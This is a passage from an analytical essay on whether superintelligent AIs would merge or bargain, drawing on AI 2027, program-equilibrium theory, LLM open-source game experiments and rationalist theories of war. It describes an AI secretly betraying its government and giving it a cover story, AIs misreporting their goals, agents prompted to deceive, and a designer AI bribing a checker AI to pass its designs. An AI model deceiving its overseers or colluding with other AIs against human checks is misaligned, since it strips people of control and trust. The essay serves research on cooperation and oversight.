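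The "slowdown" ending has a different American system, Safer-4, which does have the goals its makers intended. In July 2028 DeepCent-2 contacts it without the Chinese government's knowledge, admits that it doesn't care about China, and asks what Safer-4 will offer. Safer-4 and the United States are stronger, so Safer-4 gets the rights to most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. DeepCent-2 also agrees to let Safer-4 overthrow the Chinese government in return for a few per cent more of those resources. Safer-4 reports all this to the White House, while DeepCent-2 gives Beijing a cover story about a peace treaty.

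Only the race ending describes a full merger. In the slowdown ending, Consensus-1 mainly enforces the treaty, and Safer-4 and its successors still run governments and advise people afterwards. This Consensus-1 is closer to the enforcement agency that Bostrom imagined than to a single successor to both AIs.

The scenario's answer to the handover problem is that both sides gradually replace their chips with new ones that run only Consensus-1. According to *AI 2027*, a side that backed out when the replacement was 30% complete would have to fight that 30% of its own infrastructure as well as all of its opponent's. Hidden data centres also matter less, because most of the country's own machines would be bound to hunt them down.

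This works best when the two sides have equal computing power. If each starts with 100 units, a side that defects after 30% of the chips have been replaced has 70 units against 130. But if they start with 120 and 80, the stronger side controls more than half the total until it has replaced a sixth of its chips. It could defect before then and expect to win, unless the weaker side had persuaded it to start replacing chips first.

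The story is fiction, so it isn't evidence that AIs would merge, and its plot depends on the AIs being able to control what their successor wants. It is more useful as an example of how the terms of a merger might depend on each side's power. A later scenario, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), adds two American companies only a month behind the leader. According to a reader's comment on that scenario, its version of Consensus-1 limits one AI to 25% of the resources in space and another to 50%, and leaves the rest to be distributed among humans. There too, several owners with different goals survive under one enforcer.

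### Goals that are hard to extract or easy to misreport

Today's AIs are trained neural networks with no utility function written into them. An AI that can't state its own goals precisely would have nothing to put into the weighted sum. Dai replied that the AIs might isolate the parts of their networks that evaluate outcomes and train a successor on a weighted average of those parts' outputs. He added that AIs whose goals were easy to separate out could merge and would outcompete the rest.

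The last claim is speculative, since such AIs might be worse at other things. Dai's fallback argument is stronger. Even without utility functions, two AIs could negotiate over what a successor should value and build it together, much as a company writes a document describing how its AI should behave. *AI 2027* relies on the same idea, that an AI that can make a superintelligence follow a specification can also make one follow a treaty. But AIs can merge this way safely only after they have learned to control the goals of minds at least as capable as themselves. Human researchers haven't learned to do this, and an AI that hadn't either would risk handing everything to a successor that served neither party.

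Even an AI that knows its own goals might lie about them. Critch lists this among the unsolved problems of his approach, noting that a party may exaggerate what it would get without a deal. In the war example, if the first AI convinces the second that its chance of winning is 0.7 instead of 0.6, the first AI's share of the merged resources rises from 0.58 to 0.66. If both AIs bluff, they may lose the deal altogether. Suppose the first claims a 0.8 chance of winning and the second claims 0.6. Fighting would then supposedly be worth 0.64 to the first and 0.48 to the second. These add up to more than 1, so no division could satisfy both.

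An AI could also hide that it doesn't care about something. DeepCent-2 tells Safer-4 that it doesn't care about China, and then gets only a few per cent more for abandoning China. If it had pretended to be loyal, it might have demanded more.

Inspecting each other's code might expose such lies, but inspection is also risky. *Agenda*, a proposal for infrastructure that would let humans trade with partly misaligned AIs, points out that a fair deal may require both sides to reveal private information, and that either could then walk away and use it. An AI that disclosed its weapons to prove its strength would teach its rival how to counter them. The proposal suggests a "negotiation box", where a trusted delegate for each side bargains. If only the final terms left the box, a failed negotiation would give nothing away. The two sides would still have to trust the box, so they would again face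 the difficulty of building a machine with a rival.

### AIs that answer to humans

Dai warns in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* that a corrigible AI could probably not merge with one that isn't. The problem is who would control the successor. If humans could change it, the non-corrigible AI might lose everything it had bargained for, but if they couldn't, the corrigible AI would have helped to remove their control. Two AIs that accept correction from different governments would have a similar problem, because they would need to settle who could shut down the successor.

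Because of this competitive handicap, Dai is pessimistic about some approaches to AI safety. However, the humans overseeing an AI could permit the merger. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the American government approves replacing its chips, even though Consensus-1 will put the treaty above any later order or attempt to retrain it. The AI that accepts correction can thus make its deal, but only because its overseers give up the power to correct the new system, so they would have to be very confident in the terms.

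The size of the handicap also depends on how much merging improves the odds of winning a war. If two of three equally strong AIs merge and the third can't, the third could still seek a treaty with the merged AI, on terms set by their chances in a war that would destroy a fifth of all resources. If the merged AI would win two times in three, in proportion to its size, and the two sides split equally the resources they save by not fighting, the third AI gets about 37% of the total. That is slightly more than the one-third share it would have received in a merger of all three. If the merged AI would win four times in five, the third AI's share falls to 26%, or to the 16% it could expect from fighting if it couldn't get a binding treaty.

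## Programs that read each other's code before they act

Two AIs might also reach a reliable agreement without merging. Each would read the other's program before acting, and would cooperate only if it could see that the other would too. Economists and computer scientists have worked on this idea since the 1980s and have proved that it works for some idealised programs. It is much less clear whether it would work for AIs built like today's.

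The usual test case is the prisoner's dilemma. Caspar Oesterheld, who studies cooperation between AIs at Carnegie Mellon University, describes a simple version in Daniel Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026). Two strangers, A and B, each choose once between taking $1 and giving the other person $3, without seeing the other's choice. The table shows what A and B earn, in that order.

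| | B gives | B takes |
|---|---|---|
| A gives | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A takes | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A earns a dollar more by taking, and the same is true for B. If both care only about their own money, both take and get $1 each, though they would have got $3 each if both had given. Game theorists call giving "cooperating" and taking "defecting". They call an outcome a Nash equilibrium if no player could do better by changing only his own choice. The only Nash equilibrium in this game is for both players to defect.

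### Cooperating only with an exact copy

In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Moshe Tennenholtz changed the game so that each player submits a computer program to make their choices. Each program can read the other's text before choosing. A *program equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium of this new game, meaning that no player could do better by submitting a different program.

His program for the prisoner's dilemma compares the two texts, cooperates if they are identical, and defects otherwise. When both players submit it, each earns 3. A player who submits anything else against it earns at most 1, because it defects. Cooperation is therefore stable even though the players meet only once and no court enforces a deal. The economist Preston McAfee and the game theorist J. V. Howard had both described such a program in the 1980s.

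This program's weakness is that it requires identical text. Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy makes the two versions defect against each other, even though comments have no effect on what a program does. Oesterheld gives the example of one programmer who writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and another who writes "if they are different, defect, otherwise cooperate". They had the same idea, but because their texts differ, both programs defect and each gets 1. AIs from rival companies would fail in the same way unless they had agreed beforehand on a common text to submit.

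Looser comparisons are easy to fool. In a programming tournament held around 2014, many entries searched the opponent's code for particular words. As Oesterheld remembers it, the winner contained those words and defected anyway.

### Cooperating after finding a proof

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues looked for programs that respond to what the opponent will do instead of how its code is written. Their program FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers that can also express facts about programs. As long as these axioms prove only true statements, no opponent can defect while FairBot cooperates.

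A FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will. When two FairBots play each other, each one's choice seems to depend on the other's, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent.

Löb's theorem, which the logician M. H. Löb published in 1955, settles the matter. For any statement P, if a system of axioms can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can also prove P itself. The system can therefore prove such a sentence only about statements it can prove anyway. This is surprising because we might expect a trustworthy system to be able to prove it about every statement. But if the system could prove "if 0 = 1 has a proof, then 0 = 1", it could also prove that 0 = 1.

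The proof that two FairBots cooperate goes as follows. Let A be the statement "FairBot 1 cooperates" and B the statement "FairBot 2 cooperates".

1. FairBot 2 cooperates if it finds a proof of A. So if A has a proof, B is true.
2. FairBot 1 cooperates if it finds a proof of B. So if B has a proof, A is true.
3. Any proof of "A and B" supplies a proof of A and a proof of B. So if "A and B" has a proof, then "A and B" is true.
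4. All this follows from the text of the two programs, so Peano arithmetic can prove the conclusion of step 3.
5. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic can therefore prove "A and B".
6. Each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, and so it cooperates.

We can see why step 5 works by building a sentence that refers to itself. Let S be the sentence "if S has a proof, then both FairBots cooperate". Suppose that S has a proof. By checking that proof, the system can also prove that S has one. Combining this with S gives a proof that both FairBots cooperate, and by step 3 they then do. So if S has a proof, both FairBots cooperate. This conditional is S itself, so we have proved S, and since S has a proof, both FairBots cooperate.

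Barasz and colleagues credit the result to Vladimir Slepnev. Two FairBots will cooperate even if their code differs. They can be written in different programming languages or use different axioms, as long as the axioms have enough in common.

However, FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, so it earns 3 where it could have earned 4 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues think this matters because many things in the world resemble CooperateBot. A cold virus, for example, usually doesn't make you ill enough to go to hospital, but we don't think we should infect our friends in return.

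They therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects. FairBot passes the DefectBot test, but CooperateBot fails it. The table shows what each program on the left would earn against each opponent in the dollar game.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | Copy-matching program | FairBot | PrudentBot |
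|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy-matching program | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| PrudentBot | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

To prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, PrudentBot must assume that Peano arithmetic never contradicts itself. Otherwise, FairBot might find a false proof that DefectBot cooperates. Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so PrudentBot needs slightly stronger axioms for this test. PrudentBot needs the test because a program that checked only whether its opponent would cooperate with it would get the same result for CooperateBot as for a FairBot it was cooperating with, so it would have to treat them alike.

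Barasz and colleagues show that no program, including PrudentBot, can be the best possible one in the most natural sense, because for any program, someone could write an opponent that cooperates with every program except that one.

### Surprising results

FairBot and PrudentBot can search for as long as they like, which no real program can. Barasz and colleagues say that their theorems also hold for programs with a limited search, given the right settings. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, are less sure that existing results in logic are enough to cover all the programs in the earlier paper. They study two simple designs, each of which searches for proofs up to a fixed length:

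- DUPOC ("Defect Unless Proof Of Cooperation") is a FairBot with a limited search.
- CUPOD ("Cooperate Unless Proof Of Defection") gives its opponent the benefit of the doubt.

If the limit is high enough, two CUPODs defect and two DUPOCs cooperate, even though CUPOD looks friendlier. The DUPOCs cooperate for the same reason that two FairBots do. The argument for the CUPODs is the six steps above with "cooperates" replaced by "defects". If there is a proof that both defect, each will find it and defect, and by Löb's theorem there is such a proof.

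The length limit can also change the outcome. A CUPOD limited to proofs of at most ten characters will cooperate with DefectBot, because no proof that DefectBot defects is that short. With a limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, it will find a proof and defect.

Critch and colleagues conclude that game theory is a poor tool for predicting even a single game between programs whose code we know completely. Programs that look cooperative may not be, and small details can affect the outcome. This should make us less confident in any claim that superintelligences obviously would, or obviously wouldn't, cooperate once they had read each other's code.

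The search for a proof could also take too long. The programs in the paper try every string of characters in alphabetical order. With an alphabet of 100 symbols, there are 10¹⁰⁰ strings of only 50 characters. Real proof-finding software searches much more efficiently, and Critch and colleagues expect their results to hold for it too. But none of these theorems shows that an AI could find the proof it needed in time.

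### Cooperating after a simulation

A program could avoid proofs by running its opponent's code to see what it does. But the opponent's code may run the first program's code, which runs the opponent's code again, and so on forever.

In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) found a simple way to keep such programs from simulating each other forever. His program cooperates with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates how the opponent would act against it and copies that action. When two such programs meet, each level of simulation has a chance ε of ending the chain with a decision to cooperate, and every program further up copies that decision, so both always cooperate. If ε is 5%, the chain contains 20 programs on average. Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

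In the dollar game, an opponent that cooperates with probability p earns on average

1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)p.

With ε at 5%, the opponent earns 1.15 if it always defects and 3 if it always cooperates. Cooperating earns the opponent more as long as ε is below two-thirds. However, Oesterheld's program sometimes cooperates with a defector, and like FairBot it cooperates with CooperateBot when it could earn more by defecting. Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) argues that programs that simulate their opponents can cooperate with programs that search for proofs about them.

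Oesterheld thinks simulation takes less computation than proof search, but Critch and colleagues reply that a well-designed proof search could be faster because it can skip the loops that a simulation has to follow.

Simulation becomes harder with more than two players. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2025) that Oesterheld's program doesn't generally work for three or more. This is probably because, if each of three programs simulates the other two, every simulation can start two more, and the number of simulations may grow forever unless ε is at least one half. If all the programs use the same random numbers, every branch can stop at the same level. Cooper and colleagues designed more general programs and proved that, without shared randomness, simulation can't achieve every outcome that text comparison can. Twenty AIs that relied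 on simulation might therefore need a source of random numbers that they all trusted.

### Too many stable deals

Tennenholtz also proved a "folk theorem", named after similar results about repeated games that game theorists knew long before anyone published them. He showed that any payoffs the players could produce are possible in a program equilibrium, as long as every player gets at least his *threat point*. This is the lowest payoff to which the other players can hold him if he responds as well as he can. In the dollar game, each player's threat point is 1.

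To reach a particular outcome, all the players submit the same program, which lists an action for each player and a punishment for each player who doesn't comply. Before acting, every program checks the others' texts. If they all match, the players take the listed actions. If exactly one player has submitted something different, the rest punish him.

This works for fair deals, but it works just as well for others. All the outcomes in the next table are stable.

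| Agreed behaviour | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|
| Both always cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| Both cooperate half the time | 2 | 2 |
| A always cooperates, B cooperates 40% of the time | 1.20 | 3.60 |
| Both always defect | 1 | 1 |

Player A does badly under the 40% deal, but if B has already submitted the program for it, A would get at most 1 by submitting anything else. If each player submits the program for his favorite deal, the texts won't match and both will earn 1.

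So inspection can make an AI's promise believable, but it doesn't determine which promises the AIs should make. The same gap appeared in the 2009 discussion of mergers. Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that in more complicated games, programs like FairBot and PrudentBot would turn the problem into one of bargaining but would not provide a way to resolve it.

More AIs make this worse. Barasz and colleagues give the example of three programs that can divide a prize only if a majority agrees on a split. If they plan to take a third each, two of them can gain by taking half each and leaving the other with nothing. The excluded program can then offer one of those two 60%, and so on. Tennenholtz's punishments don't help, because they deter one player who breaks the deal alone but not two who break it together. To act as one, many superintelligences would need an agreement that survives such offers,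 and the theorems about two-player games don't provide one.

### Language models that write the programs

Until recently, nearly all this research was theoretical. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether language models could play games in which programs read each other's code.

The researchers first tested whether the models could understand a strategy by reading its code. For each of 239 repeated prisoner's dilemma programs from a public library, a model had to predict whether the program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time, and 84% of the time when the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings. The models did worse on programs that made random choices.

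These are good results, and newer models would probably do better. But the task was much easier than deciding whether to trust another AI, because the opponent always did the same thing and read nobody's code. A superintelligence would have to predict how a rival that reads its code would respond, and the rival might have designed its own program to mislead.

Next, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write Python programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages, each with ten rounds of the game. The agents could rewrite their programs between stages after seeing the opponent's previous code. The researchers told some agents to maximise their own payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. They ran every pairing ten times.

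The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. The programs examined the opponent's code most in the first stage and much less after that, as the agents came to rely on what had happened in earlier rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, they settled on simple variants of tit for tat.

Tit for tat can sustain cooperation in a repeated game even when players can't read each other's code, so these results are little evidence of whether reading code leads to cooperation. The one-shot game would be a better test, because selfish players have no other reason to cooperate in it.

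The researchers also used the average payoffs to simulate a population in which the more successful types of agent became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. In a game where agents collect coins on a grid and can hurt each other by taking the wrong colour, the agents that simply maximised their payoff took over. Access to code evidently didn't push the agents towards one outcome, which is roughly what we would expect from the folk theorem. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also mention an earlier experiment by Hutter (2020), in which transparent agents trained by reinforcement learning did not learn to cooperate.

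### From short programs to trained networks

The agents in this experiment read short Python programs, not the neural network that wrote them. A modern AI consists mostly of billions of numbers, called weights, that training has adjusted. A rival could copy all of them and still not know what the AI would do after signing a treaty.

In December 2025, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner still contrasted "opaque neural weights" with code that people can inspect, test and sometimes formally verify. They say it is an open question whether even the code that language models write could be proved safe in a way that a machine can check. Cooper and colleagues think proving things about the output of a large neural network may be difficult or impossible. A superintelligence would presumably be much better than human researchers at such proofs, but it would have to check the network of another superintelligence,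 which might have made its own intentions hard to find.

Exact copies are an exception. Two AIs with the same weights can compare their files number by number, so the copy-matching program would work well for them. But the collapse argument is about AIs with different goals, which would normally have different weights.

One AI could simulate another by running its weights, without anyone having to understand them. But an AI that handed its weights to a rival would let the rival search them for weaknesses and secrets, and the rival would have to run a hostile superintelligence on its own computers. An AI that suspected it was in a simulation could also cooperate there and defect in reality.

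The theorems assume that each program receives the other's true code. An AI could show its rival a harmless program and run a different one, or it could run the harmless one while a hidden copy controlled its weapons. To rule this out, someone would have to inspect the hardware. Barasz and colleagues call the "perfectly reliable exchange of source code" one of the most artificial features of their set-up. They ask whether their results imply that intelligent agents will cooperate in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, and answer "no, not yet".

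In a program game, the players submit programs that read each other's code before acting, and no player can change a program after the other side has read it. Real AIs keep learning and can rewrite themselves, so inspecting one might reveal little about what it will do later. Each AI would need some way to lock in its future behaviour, at least on the matters the deal covered.

In his 2022 list *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky claims that playing AIs off against each other will stop working once they can reason about "(probability distributions over) each others' code". On this view, an AI needs only a good enough estimate of what the other will do, not perfect knowledge.

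Suppose that in the dollar game B reads A's intention correctly with probability a, and does what it expects A to do. A can then expect to earn 3a if it intends to cooperate and 1 + 3(1 − a) if it intends to defect. Cooperating earns more when a is greater than two-thirds, so B's estimate can be well short of certain.

But the accuracy B needs rises with A's reward for defecting. If defecting earned A $2.50 instead of $1, B would have to be right about 92% of the time. Superintelligences deciding whether to disarm would be in an even worse position, since an AI that was wrong once might lose everything. Yudkowsky's reply therefore works well for limited exchanges, where the parties can recover from some mistakes, but is weaker for an agreement that would turn many powers into one.

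Similarity might also make up for a lack of transparency. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite work by Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) on agents that can only partly observe each other but can reason about how similar they are. If two AIs came out of nearly the same training process, each might treat its own decision as evidence about the other's. It is uncertain how far this reasoning would hold, because AIs that were similar in most respects could still differ in an important one, such as whether they would betray someone when it was safe to do so.

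Yudkowsky's own example involves an AI that designs nanotechnology and secretly wants staples, and another that checks the designs and secretly wants paperclips. The designer commits itself to sharing half the universe with any checker that lets its designs through. This deal works only if the checker can verify the commitment, which may not be possible with trained networks. In a second version, which avoids this problem, the designer hides in its plans the code for a new superintelligence that will visibly divide the universe between them. The checker then has to understand only the new machine, not the designer. As with a merger, the designer must be able to build a powerful mind whose goals a rival can check.

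For smaller deals, two AIs could put money or computing power under the control of a short program that both could read, so neither would have to understand the other's mind. In Filan's interview, Oesterheld imagines a similar case, in which a charity publishes the source code of the system that decides its donations. The AIs' program could enforce a trade, but only over resources it controlled, so it couldn't stop either AI from building weapons elsewhere.

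## Why agents that bargain well may still fight

Two AIs that can enforce only small trades might still go to war over everything else, even though war wastes resources that a deal would save. Some people who expect superintelligences to unite think this waste makes war unlikely, but states sometimes fight despite the same waste, and political scientists have worked out why.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon also starts from the waste that fighting causes. Both sides lose something in a war, so both would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement it leads to. To explain a war between rational states, we need to say what stopped them from agreeing. Fearon thinks it isn't enough to say that there was no world government to prevent the war, or that each side expected to gain from it.

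His basic model has two sides, A and B, in a dispute over something worth 1. A would win a war with probability p, and the winner would take everything. If war costs the sides c_A and c_B, A expects p − c_A from fighting and B expects 1 − p − c_B. Both prefer peace if A's share is between

p − c_A and p + c_B.

For example, if A has a 0.6 chance of winning and each side loses 0.1 by fighting, A expects 0.5 from war and B expects 0.3. Any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both than war.

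The model measures losses from war relative to the stakes, so AIs competing for most of the resources in space might regard even a devastating war on Earth as a small loss. If each side lost only 0.01 by fighting, both would still prefer a deal to war, but only if A's share were between 0.59 and 0.61. A small mistake by either side could cause them to miss that range.

### Secrets and bluffs

If A and B were each 90% sure of winning, each would expect 0.8 from war, and no split could give both that much. Fearon argues that fully rational agents with the same information would agree about the odds, so a disagreement like this must come from something one side knows and the other doesn't, such as the strength of a secret weapon. The side with the secret, like an AI bargaining over a merger, has reasons to exaggerate its strength and to hide its plans.

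Even if both sides know the odds of victory, they may not know how much the other minds fighting. Suppose A makes a single final demand, and B's cost of war is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.3. If A demands 0.6, B always accepts. If A demands 0.7, B fights when its cost is below 0.1, which happens one time in three. A then expects

(2/3 × 0.7) + (1/3 × 0.5) ≈ 0.63,

which is slightly better than 0.6. A therefore accepts a one-in-three risk of war to gain about 0.03. B could announce that it doesn't mind fighting, but it would say so whatever its real cost. Fearon proves that in games like this, as long as A doesn't choose its demand at random, such announcements change neither the demand nor the risk.

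Secrets don't make war certain, though. The later article *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a coin came up heads.

Learning more about an opponent can also make war more likely. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell points out that Britain was very unsure of Hitler's aims for most of the 1930s and made one concession after another. By 1939 it was increasingly confident that it knew what he wanted, and it decided to fight because it was unwilling to concede that much. Powell thinks the usual models, which explain war by secrets and bluffs, can't account for such cases, because in them rational states that know everything about each other never fight.

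### When one side is getting stronger

In a *commitment problem*, a deal that would benefit everyone fails because one party can't bind itself to keep it later. Fearon's main example is a war that a declining power starts before its rival gets too strong.

Suppose A and B divide resources worth 1 in every period, and A is growing stronger. In each period A demands a share, and B either accepts or fights. The winner of a war gets everything from then on. Both sides value next period's resources at 0.9 times this period's, so all the resources from now on are worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If they fight, each side loses the equivalent of 0.1 per period, or 1 in total.

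A's chance of winning is 0.6 now, so B expects 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3 from fighting immediately. If A's chance will rise to 0.9 in the next period, B would then expect 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0 from fighting, so A could demand everything. The most A can offer B to prevent an attack now is everything in the first period. That is worth 1, which is less than the 3 B expects from fighting now, so B fights.

If A's chance of winning will rise only to 0.65, B would still expect 2.5 from fighting later, so A would have to leave B 0.25 per period. Those later payments are worth 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.25 today. If B also gets everything in the first period, peace is worth 3.25 to B, which is enough for B to wait.

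| A's chance of winning later | B's share per period later | Most B can get from peace | B's value of fighting now | B's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.25 | 3.25 | 3 | Waits |
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 2.80 | 3 | Fights |
| 0.90 | 0 | 1 | 3 | Fights |

The turning point is a rise to about 0.68. Yet both sides would do better than war if A took a permanent share of 0.6. A would then get 6 in total and B would get 4, compared with 5 and 3 from fighting. A would be willing to promise this, but in the next period it would have good reason to demand more.

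B, the declining side, knows exactly how strong A is and what A wants. In Fearon's account, B fears the peace it will have to accept once A has grown stronger, not an attack by A. Superintelligences that understood each other perfectly would have the same problem, and it might be worse for them than for states if a single discovery could greatly change their odds of winning a war.

A could prevent the war by giving away some of its new strength. Fearon notes that European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make matching gains. An AI whose lead came from chips could hand some over, and one with a better algorithm could share it. The rival would still have to check that the AI hadn't held back anything important.

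Powell shows that this kind of breakdown is quite general. It happens when power shifts in one period by more than the sides would save by avoiding war. In his version of the model, war destroys a fraction d of everything and the declining side makes the offers, so the threshold differs from the one in the table. If both sides care almost as much about the future as about the present, the declining side fights when its rival's chance of winning will rise by more than d/(1 − d). If war would destroy a fifth of everything, a rise of more than 25 percentage points is enough. If war would destroy half, the rise would have to exceed 100 percentage points, which is impossible, so the declining side never fights for this reason.

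### Other deals that are hard to keep

An advantage to attacking first can also rule out every stable deal. Suppose A and B are dividing something worth 1, and each would lose 0.1 by fighting. A would win with probability 0.75 if it struck first but only 0.45 if B did. A will attack unless it gets at least 0.65, and B will attack unless A gets at most 0.55. No split meets both conditions, though both sides would prefer an even split to a war that they started simultaneously. Repeated dealings may not help, because the victim of a first strike may not survive to retaliate. Fearon doubts that this has often caused wars between states by itself. He thinks it more often leaves less room for a deal, which makes secrets and bluffs more dangerous.

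Sometimes the thing in dispute is a source of power. In 1939 the Soviet Union wanted some tiny islands from Finland, apparently because it thought they were necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they didn't trust Stalin not to use the islands to press for more, and the two countries went to war. But Powell says that in a later model of Fearon's, the sides never fight over such concessions if each small transfer changes the odds of winning a war only slightly. They fight when a transfer makes the odds jump, as control of a mountain pass might. The gradual replacement of chips in *AI 2027* relies on no such jump occurring. A transfer of passwords or a working weapon design would be harder to divide into small steps.

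Powell adds that peace may take too many resources to maintain. Suppose two equally strong AIs each hold half of all resources, and each has an even chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of the total and leave the rest to the winner. Each can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the total from war. If each must spend more than 0.1 of the total on weapons in every period, indefinitely, to deter the other, peace leaves it with less than 0.4, and it would rather fight. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union with no end in sight might drive the United States to war.

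Fearon's third explanation is that the sides can't divide what they are fighting over. Only one prince can sit on a throne, for example. Fearon finds this less convincing because the loser could take money or some other concession instead, or the sides could draw lots. Powell argues that indivisibility is just another commitment problem. For the two AIs in the merger example, fighting was worth 0.48 and 0.32. If they couldn't divide the prize, a lottery with the same odds as the war would be worth 0.6 and 0.4. Both would prefer the lottery, but the loser might refuse to accept the result. Powell says the same about sides that like to gamble, since a lottery gives them the gamble without the damage. That leaves two basic reasons for rational agents to fight, which are that they have secrets or that they can't make binding promises.

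### What disclosure and merging could fix

Two AIs might be able to overcome both problems. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, part of a series by Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), Jesse Clifton applies Fearon's theory to artificial general intelligences (AGIs), which could do most of what human minds can. Clifton suggests that AGIs could let rivals inspect copies of them, or jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out a treaty.

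Opening up to inspection isn't always safe. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of a country that may be weak or strong. If it is strong, it can prove this by letting in its rival's inspectors, but they would also find a weak point that the rival could attack.

Suppose the country would win a war with probability 0.6 if it is strong and 0.2 if it is weak, and war costs each side 0.1. Its rival is 90% sure the country is weak, so the rival does best to offer only 0.1. A weak country would accept, but a strong one would fight because it expects 0.5 from war. The strong country could get an offer of 0.5 by letting in the inspectors, but if an attack on the weak point would then cost it 0.3, it would end up with 0.2. This is less than it expects from war, so it keeps its secret and fights.

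DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is *conditional disclosure*. Each side uses a program that reveals that side's secrets only if the other side's program is already committed to an agreed response. The strong country could reveal everything on condition that its rival gives it 0.6 and leaves the weak point alone. The rival would keep 0.4, which is better than the 0.3 it would expect from war. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem like Tennenholtz's for such programs. The sides can reach outcomes that waste nothing, but again the theorem doesn't determine which of the many stable outcomes they will choose.

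DiGiovanni and Clifton say current systems lack these abilities, and they present their result as an upper bound on how well advanced agents could cooperate. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that revealing strategies or source code "may be impractical".

Disclosure and merging would help with different causes of war.

| Cause of war | Reliable disclosure | Merging |
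|---|---|---|
| Secrets about strength or willingness to fight | Solves it if each side can restrict how the other uses what it learns | Doesn't solve it, since the AIs must first agree on terms |
| Shifting power | Doesn't solve it, since both sides may already know the odds | Solves it if they finish before power shifts |
| Advantage in striking first | Helps if it reveals preparations in time | Solves it afterwards, but the handover may be dangerous |
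| Stakes that can't be divided | Doesn't solve it | Solves it if the successor carries out the lottery |
| Clashing demands that both sides have bound themselves to | Helps only if it comes before they bind themselves | Doesn't solve it, since the clash is over the terms |
| A taste for conflict | Doesn't solve it | Doesn't solve it |

Merging would work well in the example of the rising power. If the successor's instructions permanently gave A's goals 60% of the resources, A couldn't demand more later. A binding agreement between separate AIs would also prevent A from demanding more. But building the successor takes time, and if A's chance of winning rose to 0.9 before the successor was ready, B would have the same reason to attack first.

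The last row of the table covers AIs that don't mind fighting or even enjoy it. Clifton considers an AI that wants to harm another for its own sake, and one that would rather punish its opponent forever than accept less than it asked for. Clifton thinks these extremes are unlikely, but milder versions would still leave less room for a deal. Training could produce them by accident. If developers keep only the agents that score highest relative to their opponents, an agent can succeed by hurting the others.

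### Racing to commit first

Agents that can make binding promises can also make binding threats, which can lead to war. In Fearon's basic example, both sides prefer peace if A gets between 0.5 and 0.7 of the disputed good. If A first binds itself to fight unless it gets 0.69, B does best to accept 0.31. If B first binds itself to fight unless it gets 0.49, A does best to accept 0.51. Each therefore wants to commit first. If both commit without knowing the other's demand, their demands add up to 1.18, which is more than there is to divide, and they go to war.

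Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) called this a commitment race. *The Commitment Races problem* compares it to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to throw out the steering wheel wins, unless both do. Kokotajlo argues that agents who care only about consequences will threaten anyone who might give in, and will give in to any threat they believe. They therefore have a reason to commit before they learn what others have committed to, and perhaps before they have thought carefully about what to commit to.

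Agents could end up in such a war even if they only meant to resist bullying. Kokotajlo imagines two AGIs that rewrite themselves to punish anyone who makes unreasonable demands. They use different rules for what is reasonable, so when they meet many years later, they are locked into all-out war.

The two rules in the story are standard in economics. The *Nash bargaining solution* maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. Suppose A values all resources equally, B needs only half of them to get everything it wants, and both get nothing without a deal. The Nash rule gives each side half. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives A two-thirds and B one-third, so that each achieves two-thirds of its maximum. If A insists on the second rule and B on the first, together they demand seven-sixths of the resources,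 and each considers the other a bully.

Complete honesty wouldn't help once both AIs had committed themselves. Clifton says that even agents able to disclose and commit perfectly would still face this problem, because they would sometimes have to commit without knowing what others had committed to. Partial improvements in these abilities could make matters worse if they made threats more credible and AIs issued more of them.

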